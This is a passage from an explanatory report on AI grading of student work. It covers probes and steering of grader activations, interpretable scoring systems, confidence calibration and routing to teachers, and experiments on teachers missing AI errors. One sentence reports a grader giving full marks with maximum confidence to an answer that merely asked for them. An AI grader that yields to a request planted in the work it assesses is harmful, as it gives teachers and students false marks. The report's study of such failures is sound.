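The researchers first tested whether the activations contain information about quality. For each layer, they fitted a simple formula, called a probe, to predict the human score from the activations just before the model writes its own score. They fitted the probe on all but one of the responses to a task, predicted the score of the one left out, and repeated this for every response. At the best layer, the probe accounted for an average of 77% of the variation in human scores on the essays, 63% on the emails and 43% on the short answers. It beat chance in all 25 models on the essays but in only nine on the short answers.

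The models' own scores were much worse, and their median correlation with the human scores was only 0.41. The information the probe found usually weakened by about a third between the best layer and the last. A model can therefore contain information about quality that has little effect on its score.

To find a pattern for each criterion, the researchers took 26 high-scoring responses and had Llama 3.3 make each one worse on a single criterion at a time. In one short answer, "Three tours will be given" became "Three tour will be give" for grammar and "Three tuors will be given" for spelling. Two trained markers, who knew that each version was worse on one criterion, correctly named it for all 104 versions. For each criterion, the researchers then subtracted the average activations of the worsened versions from those of the originals. This difference, called a direction, is the change in activations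 that goes with better grammar, for example, or better vocabulary.

On the emails and essays, the directions for different criteria were partly distinct, whereas they would be the same if the models represented all the criteria as one general quality. Across all tasks, the cosine similarity was 0.49 between grammar and vocabulary, and −0.10 between grammar and the relevance of the argument. On the short answers, the researchers could not tell the directions for grammar and spelling apart, which may be partly because some versions with worse spelling had also lost their capital letters. *Activations as Features* (2025) had also found that the directions for different criteria on one essay task were mostly less alike than those for the same criterion on different tasks.

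Huang and colleagues then used a method called steering to test whether the directions work as separate controls. While a model processed a response with worsened grammar, they added the grammar direction to the model's activations and recorded how the response's overall score changed. They did the same with the vocabulary direction and the others. If the model judges each criterion separately, the grammar direction should do the most to restore a score lowered by worsened grammar.

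For five of the six criteria, the matching direction raised the score by an average of 0.17 to 0.36 points. But other directions worked almost as well. Matching the direction to the fault added only 0.007 points, or about 2% of the effect. This share was much the same for the seven models whose scores agreed best with human scores, and it was 8% for the quarter of directions that the researchers could measure most reliably.

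Equal effects alone don't prove that the criteria share one control, because the researchers measured only the overall score. If a model added up separate judgements, a more favourable judgement of the vocabulary would raise the total even when the grammar was at fault. A further test provides better evidence. When the researchers removed the part that all the directions for a task have in common, the rest no longer raised the score, so most of the effect seems to come from something the criteria share. When they removed only the overlap between two directions, the remainder of each still raised the score, again by about the same amount whether or not it matched the fault.

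Each direction is based on only 5 to 12 pairs of responses. The largest model had about 10 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Most graders in actual use have had further training and may keep the criteria further apart. The models may also have learned the pattern from people, whose scores on separate criteria tend to move together. Huang and colleagues could not check this because the 75 responses had no human scores for individual criteria.

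Teachers can run a repair test, a rougher check that doesn't require looking inside the model. They correct only the spelling in a few essays and have the model score them again. If the scores for evidence rise as much as the scores for spelling, the two scores aren't separate.

### Four principles for a score that people can check

Developers can also build a grader with separate parts from the start, but few have done this for large exams. In 2023 the US National Center for Education Statistics ran a challenge to score open-ended maths answers from NAEP, the national school assessment. Several entries were nearly as accurate as human markers, but none met the criterion for interpretability.

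*Principled Design of Interpretable Automated Scoring for Large-Scale Educational Assessments* (Kim, Hardy and colleagues, 2025) describes that result and proposes four principles for doing better. The Stanford University team published the work in 2026 as *Interpretability from the Ground Up*, with the same principles.

- Faithful: the explanation describes the calculation that produced the score. A list of the points that the software added up meets this test. A rationale that a language model writes on request does not.
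- Grounded: the calculation starts from things that a person can find in the student's work, such as a statement that koalas eat eucalyptus. A number for how similar two sentences are is much harder to interpret.
- Traceable: each step has a definite task and known inputs. For example, one step decides which statements an answer contains, and another turns them into a score. Highlighting the most influential words is not enough, because it doesn't show how they led to the score.
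- Interchangeable: a person can do any step in place of the software. A teacher who finds a statement that the software missed can record it and get a new score.

### AnalyticScore, step by step

Kim and colleagues built a grader called AnalyticScore to show that these principles are workable. It marks short answers of one to five sentences:

1. GPT-4.1 receives 1,000 student answers to a question and lists 15 short statements that are common in the answers and help to distinguish them. It doesn't see any scores.
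2. A language model compares each answer with each statement. The label is 2 if the answer directly paraphrases the whole statement, 1 if it paraphrases only the main parts, and 0 otherwise, even if the answer might imply the statement.
3. A formula assigns a weight to each label of each statement, adds up the weights for an answer, and compares the total with a set of thresholds. The developers fit the weights and thresholds to answers that people have already scored.

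One example question asks how pandas in China and koalas in Australia are similar, and how both differ from pythons. Suppose a student writes that pandas live on bamboo and koalas eat only eucalyptus, while pythons eat many kinds of animals. The table uses invented weights and only three statements.

| Statement | Weight of label 0 | Weight of label 1 | Weight of label 2 | Model's label | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
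| Pandas eat only bamboo | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Koalas eat only eucalyptus | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Pythons eat many kinds of animal | 0 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 2 | 1.2 |

The total is 0.5 + 1.5 + 1.2 = 3.2. If an answer needs at least 1.0 for one point and 3.5 for two, this one gets one point. The teacher sees that the model gave the first statement a label of 1. She thinks that "live on bamboo" means the same as "eat only bamboo", so she changes the label to 2. The total rises to 4.2 and the answer gets two points.

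A formula like this would also let the teacher predict the effect of stricter grading. If the teacher raised the upper threshold from 3.5 to 4.0, answers with totals from 3.5 up to 4.0 would lose a point, and no other score would change. If the teacher instead told the model to be stricter, they couldn't be sure which scores would change.

A language model still assigns the labels, and people can't trace how. The software discards the reasons the model writes while labeling. But a teacher can read an answer and see whether it says that pandas eat only bamboo, which is much easier than working out why a model gave an essay 11 out of 20.

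The weights also need checking. A statement may get a high weight because strong students tend to make it, even if the rubric gives no credit for it. A correct idea that few students have may be missing from the 15 statements and so earn nothing. Teachers can at least see both problems by reading the list.

### What AnalyticScore costs in accuracy

Kim and colleagues tested the system on ten science and reading questions that American schoolchildren had answered. Its QWK with the human scores averaged 0.72, while two human markers reached 0.88 with each other. The best opaque method, a fine-tuned Llama model with the rubric in its prompt, reached 0.78, which is 0.06 above the system. The 2026 version reports the same gap.

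Results varied widely between questions. AnalyticScore equalled the best opaque method on one science question but fell 0.18 short on a question about an informational text. It did better than GPT-4.1, which averaged 0.63 when given a rubric and a few marked examples. However, like the older scoring engines, AnalyticScore needs scored answers, and it had more than 1,000 for each question.

To check the labels, the researchers also had seven people with PhD-level training label 150 pairs of answers and statements, then compared the majority's labels with those of a small Llama model they had fine-tuned for the task. Agreement (QWK) was 0.90 for science, 0.81 for literature and 0.72 for informational texts. When AnalyticScore used the Llama model's labels, its accuracy was almost unchanged, at 0.71.

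Most of the agreement came from the labels 0 and 2. For label 1, a partial match, the F1 score was only about 0.2 out of a possible 1 in every subject. F1 combines the share of the model's 1s that are right with the share of people's 1s that the model finds. Teachers therefore have most reason to check partial matches, like the one in the panda example.

Checking every label would take too long. The seven people needed 2.5 to 3.5 hours for 150 labels, or at least a minute each. At that speed, checking an answer with 15 statements would take at least 15 minutes, though it would be quicker if the teacher read the answer once and then checked all the labels. The software can identify which labels could move the total across a threshold, and a teacher would do better to check only those.

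### AutoSCORE and the Duolingo English Test

*AutoSCORE*, by Wang, Ding and colleagues, splits grading between two agents, meaning two requests to a language model with different instructions. The first agent fills in a form with the evidence the rubric requires. The second receives the form, the rubric and the original answer, and gives the score.

One question asks which plastic stretches most and how to improve the experiment. A valid conclusion earns one point, and each of up to two improvements earns another. A student concluded that sample B stretched most and suggested stating the type of plastic and the weight on each clamp. The form recorded a valid conclusion and one improvement, the weight, and the second agent gave the answer 2 out of 3 points. A teacher who thinks that stating the type of plastic is also an improvement can see why the answer lost a point.

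However, the second agent still has the whole answer, so its score doesn't have to follow from the form. AutoSCORE is therefore less traceable than AnalyticScore. For this rubric, a formula could replace the second agent by adding one point for the conclusion and one point per improvement, for up to two improvements. Correcting the form would then always correct the score.

Wang and colleagues compared AutoSCORE with a single request on four tasks, using three models from 2024. QWK rose in 9 of the 12 combinations of model and task. It rose most for Llama-3.1-70B on essays, from 0.43 to 0.58. Two of the three declines were on a biology question that only required counting key points. On that question, mistakes in the form may have outweighed any benefit. Such mistakes are fairly common. On 258 science answers, the first agent's count of improvements to the experiment's design matched the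 human annotators' count only 72% of the time.

The Duolingo English Test, which universities use to judge applicants' English, gives an overall score from 10 to 160. Huang and colleagues describe how the test limits the influence of language models. It divides writing ability into several parts and measures each with a set of features. A feature from a language model can affect only one part, and can change the overall score only through that part. In its technical report, Duolingo argues that scoring directly with deep learning "cedes both control and verifiability".

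In a simplified example, suppose a writing score is the average of four parts, each out of 10, and a language model rates only one of them, coherence. If its rating is 2 points too high, the writing score is 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5 points too high. A model that gave the writing score directly could be wrong by any amount the 10-point scale allows.

The rule limits how far an error can spread, but it doesn't ensure that the coherence rating is only about coherence. The model still has the whole text, and it might rate a text with many spelling mistakes as less coherent. Scoring each criterion in a separate request has the same weakness. AnalyticScore should be less prone to it, because an overall impression is less likely to affect a judgment about whether an answer contains a particular statement.

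### Essays whose quality is not a sum of parts

Adding up statements suits a question about pandas because each correct fact earns credit regardless of the others. In an essay, the value of one part can depend on the rest. A joke might improve a light-hearted essay and spoil a serious one. A formula that gives the joke a fixed weight can only push both scores in the same direction, so it scores one of the essays wrongly, and changing the thresholds doesn't help.

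A developer could replace the joke with a broader feature, such as whether the humour suits the essay, but a language model would then have to judge the tone of the whole essay. A teacher would find that judgement almost as hard to check as an overall score. As the features capture more of an essay's quality, more of the grading happens inside the model, and the formula doesn't explain that part.

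It is hard to say how much this reduces accuracy. Kim and colleagues tested only short answers. AnalyticScore's average gap to the best opaque method was 0.04 in science, where answers are mostly facts, and 0.08 to 0.09 in reading, but ten questions are too few to be sure the subject caused the difference. AutoSCORE improved essay scoring, though its second agent could still judge each essay as a whole.

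Good agreement with human scores also wouldn't show that a grader measures each criterion. Rangel and Davalos's results for essay length showed that a formula can predict human scores fairly well without measuring what makes an essay good. In Huang and colleagues' models, the direction for spelling had the strongest effect on the score, while the direction for the argument's relevance had no detectable effect. A grader with the same imbalance could still agree with human markers on most essays if students who spell well also tend to argue well.

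The division of work that the CoGrader instructors wanted seems sensible for essays in general. The model can score criteria that a teacher can check one at a time, such as grammar or the required facts, while the teacher judges the argument as a whole. The teacher could also give a few essays an overall score before adding up the criterion scores. If the overall score and the sum differ widely on an essay that is clearly good, the rubric is probably missing whatever makes the essay good.

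## When should the model pass an answer to the teacher?

Few teachers have time to check every score a model proposes. Routing limits the checking to the answers scored with the lowest confidence. The software needs a confidence for each score, from 0% to 100%, and a threshold. If the threshold is 80%, the software accepts a score with 85% confidence and sends an answer scored with 60% confidence to the teacher.

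A higher threshold gives the teacher more work but, if confidence tracks correctness, leaves fewer wrong scores among those the software accepts.

### What a confidence of 80% should mean

A model's confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right, so that 80% of scores given with 80% confidence are correct. To check this, researchers sort scores into bands of similar confidence and compare the average confidence in each band with the share of correct scores. If a model is 90% confident in each of ten scores and seven are correct, the gap is 20 percentage points. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of scores in each band.

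Temperature scaling adjusts confidence with a single number, the temperature T:

new probability of score g = exp(z_g ÷ T) ÷ (sum of exp(z_h ÷ T) over all possible scores h),

where z_g is the logarithm of the probability the model first gave to score g. The confidence is the highest of the new probabilities. Here is an invented answer worth up to 2 points.

| Score | z | Original probability (T = 1) | T = 2 | T = 0.5 |
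|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4.61 | 1% | 8% | 0.0% |
| 1 | −3.22 | 4% | 16% | 0.2% |
| 2 | −0.05 | 95% | 76% | 99.8% |

A temperature T above 1 lowers the confidence and one below 1 raises it, but the most likely score is still 2. Developers choose T by trying many values on answers a teacher has already marked and keeping the one with the smallest calibration error.

Good calibration doesn't guarantee useful routing. If a model is right 80% of the time and reports 80% confidence for every answer, it is perfectly calibrated, but no threshold can separate its correct answers from its wrong ones. Alves and Vermeersch (2026) found something close to this in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, where a small model answered general questions, mostly about short passages. The model's ratings of its own confidence had a calibration error of only 7 points, but the ratings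 were nearly the same for right and wrong answers. A formula fitted to the model's internal activations had an error of 22 points, yet it gave a correct answer higher confidence than a wrong one about 88% of the time. The formula is better for routing because anyone with enough marked answers can find a suitable threshold for it, even if the answers it scores at 60% aren't right 60% of the time.

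### CHiL(L)Grader

Raikote, Randl and colleagues (2026), in *CHiL(L)Grader*, built a system that combines temperature scaling, routing and learning from teachers' corrections. They fine-tuned a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B, on marked short answers from a master's course in data mining, primary school science and engineering courses. They report that the system scored 35% to 65% of answers automatically with a QWK of at least 0.80 across the three datasets. Their detailed results are less impressive:

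| Answers | Share accepted | QWK, accepted | QWK, sent to teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data mining | 35% | 0.88 | 0.54 |
| Engineering, threshold 50% | 90% | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| Engineering, threshold 80% | 45% | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| Science, after one round of corrections | 36% | 0.76 | 0.25 |
| Science, after two rounds | 43% | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| Science, after three rounds | 48% | 0.72 | 0.50 |

Data mining and engineering passed 0.80 with 35% and 45% of answers accepted, but science never did.

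The researchers emphasise the gap of 0.347 between accepted and rejected answers in data mining. It comes from 131 answers, of which the system accepted 46 and rejected 85. The model had scored 69 of the rejected answers wrongly, so a teacher reviewing them would mostly have spent time on real errors. However, the paper's figures imply that only 21 of the 46 accepted scores matched the teacher's exactly. Another 20 were one point off, on scales of 5 to 10 points, and 5 were further off. QWK was still 0.88, even though more than half of the accepted scores differed from the teacher's, because it penalises small differences lightly.

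After each round, the system fine-tunes the model on the corrected answers, mixed with similar answers from earlier exams. When the researchers left out the older answers in a test with a Llama model, its QWK fell from 0.863 to 0.025. With the older answers included, the corrections helped mainly on questions the model hadn't trained on. Over all the data mining answers, accepted or not, QWK rose from 0.365 to 0.474 on those questions, but only from 0.705 to 0.719 on the others. These tests used existing grades instead of teachers' corrections, so anchoring could not affect the corrections.

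### CHiLLER and its 12 large errors

The same team's next system runs on a university's own computers. In *CHiLLER*, Raikote, Randl and colleagues (2027) tested it on 180 answers from a 2025 data mining exam, using a threshold of 50%.

The system sent 29 answers (16.1%) to the teacher and accepted the grader's scores for the other 151. Those 29 answers included 9 (75%) of the grader's 12 large errors, meaning scores at least two marks from the teacher's. Picking 29 answers at random would have caught about two. Of the 151 accepted scores, 124 matched the teacher's, 24 were one mark off and 3 were large errors.

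This is good evidence that low confidence pointed to errors on this exam, but much weaker evidence that another school would catch three quarters of its errors. One more error caught or missed would have changed the 75% by 8 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 47% to 91%. Even that interval assumes the answers are independent, although they came from one course and one exam.

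The test also required a lot of marking beforehand. Raikote and colleagues used 657 of the exam's 976 answers, already marked, to adapt the grader and another 139 to calibrate it. A teacher following this procedure would mark those 796 answers before routing began and another 29 afterwards, and would avoid marking only 151, or 15% of the exam. The saving would be larger if fewer marked answers were enough or the exam had many more students, but the researchers did not test this.

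When an answer reaches the teacher, CHiLLER highlights the words that most affected the score. To find them, it estimates how sensitive the probability of the proposed score is to small changes in the numbers that represent each word. The highlights show how strongly a word influenced the score, but not whether the word raised or lowered it. The display also leaves out common words, which may include "not". The paper reports no deletion test, so we don't know how accurately the highlights reflect what the model relied on.

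The researchers use a second, larger model to write the feedback because the fine-tuned grader often made things up when it wrote feedback itself. The software looks up the five passages from the lecture slides and transcripts most similar to the question and answer. The larger model then describes what the answer covers and what is missing, citing those passages. If the software finds nothing similar enough, it marks the feedback as uncited. The citations let a teacher check the feedback against the course, but they don't explain the score, which came from a different model.

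### A class of 200 answers

Suppose a class hands in 200 short answers and a grader makes errors at the same rate as CHiLLER did. The teacher needs two minutes per answer and correctly marks every answer they receive. Marking all 200 would take the teacher 400 minutes.

| | Accept everything | Threshold 50% | Threshold 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers sent to the teacher | 0 | 32 | 59 |
| Teacher's time | 0 min | 64 min | 118 min |
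| Wrong scores accepted | 51 | 30 | 19 |
| Of these, off by two marks or more | 13 | 3 | 1 |

With a threshold of 50%, an hour of marking corrects 21 scores, including 10 of the 13 large errors. Raising the threshold to 60% takes almost another hour and corrects 11 more scores, only 2 of them large errors. The extra hour may be worthwhile for a final exam, but probably not for a weekly quiz. Neither threshold would satisfy a teacher who wants every mark to be exact.

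These times assume that the teacher marks the answers the model passes on from scratch. Reading the model's explanation first may not save time. For questions worth one or two marks, teachers in a trial by Uma and colleagues were fastest when they marked the answers themselves.

### Confidence from agreement

Companies that sell access to a closed model don't always reveal its probabilities. A grader can instead run the model several times and use the share of runs that give the same score as a measure of confidence.

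Deng and colleagues ran a Qwen model ten times on each short science answer. With two possible grades, raising the required agreement between runs from 55% to 95% reduced the share of answers accepted from 98% to 86% and raised accuracy on those answers from 77% to 81%. For every 1,000 answers, the teacher would mark about 126 more, and the number of wrong grades accepted would fall by about 60, to about 160. With five possible grades, the stricter rule accepted only 54% of the answers, and more than a third of the accepted grades were still wrong.

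Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, compared agreement among five runs with two methods that need less computation, using seven open-weight models to judge whether an answer met a line of the rubric. Asking the model for its confidence gave the lowest average calibration error, 0.17, compared with 0.23 for agreement and 0.24 for the probability of the model's "yes" or "no". But none of the methods separated right from wrong verdicts well. If a school could tolerate errors in 5% of the verdicts it accepted, even the best combinations of model and method would let it accept only about 11% to 20% of all verdicts.

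Disagreement between different models may be a better sign of a wrong score than disagreement between repeated runs of the same model. In *Towards Reliable LLM Grading Through Self-Consistency and Selective Human Review* (Korthals, Akrong and colleagues, 2026), three models each graded 46 students' answers to 130 questions 20 times. Combining the models identified wrong scores better than using one model alone. In a simulation, passing only selected answers to the teacher cut manual grading time by 40% to 90%, depending on the assignment. A further analysis with GPT-5 suggested that a stronger model might not need human review, but one group of 46 students is weak evidence for removing it.

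Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs*, also looked at the student answers. They grouped answers with similar meanings and checked whether people had given the answers in each group the same score. A new answer resembling a group with differing scores was probably hard to mark. Combining this check with the answer's length and three measures of the model's confidence worked better than any one of those measures. Setting aside the least certain 40% of answers raised accuracy on the rest from 70% to about 90%. The method needed human scores for about 456 answers.

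Uma, Ghosh and Mustaqim (2026), in *Smarter Together*, modelled a grader on how primary maths teachers in Singapore mark. One request to a language model picks out the relevant marking guidelines, and another writes a rubric. Two more requests mark the answer separately. If the two marks differ on any criterion, an arbitrator chooses between them. A final request reviews all this and labels the mark High or Low confidence, with instructions to choose Low if any credible doubt remains.

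The system's marks matched the verified human marks on 98% of one-mark answers and 84% of four-mark answers. Of the 2,000 marks, 191 were wrong. Uma and colleagues don't report how many of those 191 had a High label, so a school can't judge from their results how safe it would be to accept every High mark. A teacher also can't adjust the threshold, because there are only two labels.

The labels influenced teachers. In the trial, 14 teachers accepted 84% of marks labelled High and 48% of those labelled Low when they could see a step-by-step explanation. But they changed only 57% of the wrong High marks they looked at. One teacher asked, "If your AI isn't 100% accurate, how is its confidence accurate?" All 14 worked for Geniebook, the company that supplied the answers and employs two of the three researchers.

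### Why confident errors escape

Repeated runs reveal only errors that vary from run to run. If a rubric leaves out a valid method, the model may mark that method wrong every time. The two markers in the Singapore system share a rubric and a set of guidelines. Uma and colleagues traced 37% of the system's errors to badly constructed rubrics and 26% to gaps in the guidelines. When both markers make the same mistake on every criterion, the arbitrator never sees the answer.

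Different models can also agree on a wrong score, as all five did on the swimming-pool answer in the Durham study when they had no reference solution.

Unanimous errors can be common. In the experiments by Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues, about a quarter of the verdicts were wrong, but the five runs disagreed on only 10.5% of all verdicts. Even if every split vote had been an error, more than half of the errors would still have been unanimous.

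Students could also exploit a grader's confidence. Raikote and colleagues found that a version of CHiLLER with too little adaptation to the course gave full marks, with maximum confidence, to an answer that was just a request for them. Temperature scaling wouldn't reliably detect such an error, because it applies the same correction to every answer and so can't separate a wrong score from an equally confident correct one.

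### Why a threshold may fail on the next question

Suppose a model grades 50 answers to each of two questions and is 90% confident in every score. All 50 scores are correct on the easier question and 40 on the harder one. The model is perfectly calibrated over both questions, because 90 of the 100 scores are correct. But if it passes an answer to the teacher only when its confidence is below 85%, it will pass on none of the ten answers it scored wrongly.

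Real graders show similar differences. The best temperature for CHiL(L)Grader was 0.34 in data mining, where the model was underconfident, and 1.82 in engineering, where it was overconfident. On science answers, the QWK of its accepted scores fell from 0.76 in one batch to 0.41 in the next. Even within the data mining course, a temperature set on earlier years made CHiLLER overconfident on the 2025 exam.

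A threshold chosen on one assignment can carry over to similar ones. Korthals and colleagues chose theirs on their first assignment, and it still identified likely errors on the other four. But the time saved varied widely, so a teacher couldn't have predicted their workload from the first assignment.

Setting a separate threshold for each question would be safer, but it takes many marked answers. If a teacher checks 20 scores above a threshold and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 14%, since 0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05. Lowering that limit to 5% takes about 60 scores without an error. The teacher also needs to check answers the software would have accepted, because checking only the answers it passes on can't reveal errors in scores the software gave with high confidence. For a class of 30, it would be quicker to mark every answer.

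## Do teachers catch the model's mistakes?

The estimates for a class of 200 assumed that the teacher correctly marks every answer the model passes on. That is optimistic if the teacher sees the model's score first. In experiments, people who see wrong suggestions correct some but let many through, even when the right answer is easy to work out.

Both anchoring and automation bias can lead teachers to miss the model's mistakes. A score can anchor a teacher whether it came from a person or a machine, while automation bias only concerns machines. A school needs to know which bias it is dealing with, since reminding teachers that AI makes mistakes would probably do little to reduce anchoring.

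### A wrong mark from a colleague or an AI

In *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 teachers in Greece to review a deliberately wrong mark. Each teacher saw one exercise from their own field, a list showing which of the student's five answers were correct, and a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. The researchers randomly told each teacher that the 5 came from either a colleague or an AI grading system.

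They also varied the direction of the error. The fair mark was 8 in the harsh version, where four of the five answers were correct, and 2 in the lenient version, where only one was. Teachers could work out the fair mark by counting the correct answers. The table shows how far their own marks were from the fair one on average.

| Suggested mark | Fair mark | Average gap, "colleague" | Average gap, "AI" |
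|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (too harsh) | 8 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 5 (too lenient) | 2 | 1.9 | 1.8 |

A teacher who left the 5 alone would have a gap of 3 points, so in the harsh version about half of the error remained regardless of who had supposedly made it, and slightly more remained when it was supposedly the AI. These averages don't show how many teachers accepted the 5. A gap of 1.5 could mean that every teacher moved halfway to the fair mark, or that half corrected the 5 fully and half left it alone.

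In the lenient version, the label made no statistically significant difference, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one in the harsh version. When Goulas and colleagues analysed the two versions together, the label's effect did differ significantly between them.

The effect of the AI label on harsh marks was clearest among teachers under 51 (0.46 points), those with a master's degree or doctorate (0.44), humanities teachers (0.53) and teachers who felt confident with technology (0.49). It was small and could have been zero among older teachers, those with only a bachelor's degree, science and maths teachers, and those less confident with technology. Some of these estimates overlap considerably, so the differences between groups may be partly due to chance. Still, there is no sign that being comfortable with technology helps a teacher catch an AI's mistakes.

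The teachers didn't think highly of AI grading. On a scale from −5 to 5, they rated its fairness at 0.0 on average, their willingness to let AI grade at −1.0, and its ethical acceptability at −1.3. Most of their written reservations were about students' circumstances, and one teacher asked whether AI could take account of an absence due to illness. The mistake they were shown was much simpler, since four correct answers out of five should score 8 out of 10. They still corrected it less when they thought an AI had made it.

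Goulas and colleagues attribute this mainly to a belief that the AI was competent. They estimate that perceived ability accounts for 73% of the label's effect on harsh marks and perceived responsibility for 47%. The two shares overlap, so they can't be added. But the teachers rated the grader after giving their own mark, and some who kept the 5 may have rated the grader's ability highly to justify keeping it. Goulas and colleagues also report that teachers considered human graders more able than AI in both versions, which is hard to reconcile with their explanation.

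### Where the 22% comes from

The paper's main result is that the AI label made the gap 22% larger in the harsh version. That percentage is a regression estimate of 0.302 points divided by the average gap for a colleague's mark, 1.386 points. The raw average gap for the AI's mark is 1.586 points, which is only 0.200 points, or 14%, larger. The results table, whose figures differ from those in the text by about 0.002, shows how the estimate grew.

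| Comparison | Extra gap with the AI label | As a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Raw averages | 0.20 | 14% |
| Teachers in the same field and county | 0.26 | 19% |
| Also adjusted for personal characteristics | 0.30 | 22% |

About two thirds of the increase comes from adjusting for the teacher's field and county. The rest comes from adjusting for gender, age, education, experience, years since graduation, study abroad, and how generously the teacher had marked a practice exercise.

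Such adjustments are legitimate because random assignment makes groups similar only on average, and one group can still end up with more teachers from a county that marks strictly. A regression corrects for this, though the size of the correction is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the adjusted estimate runs from 0.10 to 0.50 points, which includes the raw difference of 0.20. It is therefore safer to say that the AI label added 0.2 to 0.3 points to the gap than to rely on the 22% figure.

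### How much is due to the AI label?

Every teacher in the Greek experiment saw a suggested mark, so the experiment can measure the effect of labelling the suggestion as AI but not the effect of the suggestion itself. Suppose teachers would have given the harshly marked exercise 7.5 without a suggestion, 6.6 after seeing a 5 from a colleague, and 6.4 after seeing a 5 from an AI. The suggestion would then have lowered the mark by 0.9 points and the AI label by another 0.2, but the experiment would show only the 0.2. Goulas and colleagues also describe strong anchoring on the suggestion, but they can't measure its strength without a group that marked unaided.

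*AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) suggests that seeing a model's verdict strongly affects people's own judgments. In its experiment, 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited online judged whether a tutor had praised a student effectively, for example by mentioning the student's effort. Participants judged 20 responses in each of five conditions, and in four of the conditions they saw a verdict from GPT-4. GPT-4 was wrong about 4 of every 20 responses. The table shows how often participants misjudged those four.

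| What participants saw | Tutors wrong | Others wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI verdict | 52% | 54% |
| AI verdict | 66% | 76% |
| Verdict and highlighted passages | 65% | 79% |
| Verdict and written reasons | 75% | 80% |
| Verdict, highlights and reasons | 72% | 84% |

The verdict alone raised the tutors' error rate by 14 percentage points and the others' by 22. Written reasons raised it further, while highlighting made no significant difference. Even people who saw no verdict were wrong more than twice as often about these four responses as about the other sixteen. The model apparently made its mistakes mostly on responses that people also find hard to judge, so reviewers may be least able to help where the model is most often wrong.

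When GPT-4 was right, its verdict made people more accurate. Overall, accuracy improved slightly, but people with AI help were right only 70% to 77% of the time, while GPT-4 alone was right 80% of the time. The tutors followed it less than the others did, so they avoided some of its mistakes but also missed some correct answers. People spent only 6 to 13 seconds on each judgement, and a teacher marking an essay may check more carefully.

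### Wrong scores planted among correct ones

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) measured how often reviewers notice a wrong score among mostly reasonable ones, using teaching videos rather than student work. Twelve people with teaching experience, recruited from universities in Taiwan, scored 12 videos from 1 to 5 on ten criteria, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They first scored every video blind, then saw an AI grader's scores and reasons, rated how far they agreed with each score, and could change their own.

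The researchers replaced some of the AI's scores with ones at least two points higher or lower. They warned the reviewers that the AI could be wrong, but didn't tell them that some errors were deliberate. They excluded errors that a reviewer could not have verified from the video, which left 26. An error counted as caught if the reviewer rated their agreement 1 or 2 out of 5.

Reviewers caught 44% of the errors and wrongly disagreed with 10% of the correct scores. They caught 29% of two-point errors and 41% of three-point errors. They caught only 55% of four-point errors, which turn the lowest possible score into the highest or the reverse.

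Dong and colleagues emphasise that the expert reviewers could tell wrong scores from correct ones. This is true on average, since the reviewers agreed less with a planted error than with a correct score in about 77% of comparisons, but they could still have missed most of the individual errors.

Reviewers revised their own scores in only 21% of the cases with planted errors, and 17% of those revisions, about 11 of 312 ratings, went towards the wrong score. Each reviewer had already scored the video, so one who missed an error and did nothing kept a score that the error hadn't affected. But if a grading tool fills in the model's score by default, a teacher who misses an error and does nothing leaves the error in place.

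Reviewers seemed to score more accurately after seeing AI scores that the researchers had not altered. Their average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points. Some of this improvement may have come from scoring the same videos twice, which the study can't rule out because no group did so without AI. The person who set the reference scores had also seen the AI's comments, and the improvement was only 0.05 to 0.10 points when the researchers used the blind human scores as the reference instead. But the AI did find a mistake that all 12 reviewers had missed, in a biology video that placed DNA copying in the wrong phase of cell division.

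### AI-drafted comments in an economics course

In the experiments above, people reviewed short exercises, tutors' praise or videos. Lu, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions*, studied feedback on essays in a trial with 354 students and 11 teaching assistants in an introductory economics course at the University of Michigan. For each line of the rubric, a system called FeedbackWriter highlights the relevant sentences in an essay, marks the criterion as satisfied or missing, and drafts a comment. The comment box starts empty, and the teaching assistant decides whether to insert the AI's draft, insert one of the instructor's old comments, or write a new one.

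The researchers randomly assigned the assistants and their sections to use FeedbackWriter or a version without AI for the first of two assignments, then switched each group to the other version for the second. With the AI, assistants wrote an average of 10.5 comments instead of 6.6 on first drafts of the first assignment, and 15.1 instead of 7.5 on first drafts of the second. They also scored more consistently, but spent about the same time on each essay, partly because they had to check and edit the AI's suggestions.

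Students who received the AI-assisted comments scored about 5 percentage points, or half a standard deviation, higher on their revised essays. But the researchers scored the revisions with the same GPT-4o procedure that had assessed the essays for FeedbackWriter, so some of the gain may come from students meeting the rubric as GPT-4o applies it. The two groups did equally well on a test after the revision.

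The assistants overturned 11.3% of the AI's judgements. This doesn't show what share of its mistakes they caught, because nobody checked how many of the judgements were wrong. An expert who separately checked 60 essays disagreed with about 15% of judgements made by the same procedure, so the assistants probably missed some mistakes, unless the expert was stricter or more lenient than they were. Overturned judgements fell from 4.7 per first draft on the first assignment to 0.7 on the second. Lu and colleagues attribute the drop to clearer rubrics, but different assistants used the AI on the second assignment, and they may have checked it less.

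In interviews, assistants said they made up their own minds before looking at the AI's judgement. They also said the AI tended to be too strict, and that they preferred this because a criterion wrongly marked missing was easy to correct, while one wrongly marked "satisfied" was harder to notice. One said, "If it said it was good when it wasn't, I might skip over something." The researchers did not measure how often the assistants caught each kind of mistake.

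### Are harsh mistakes easier or harder to correct?

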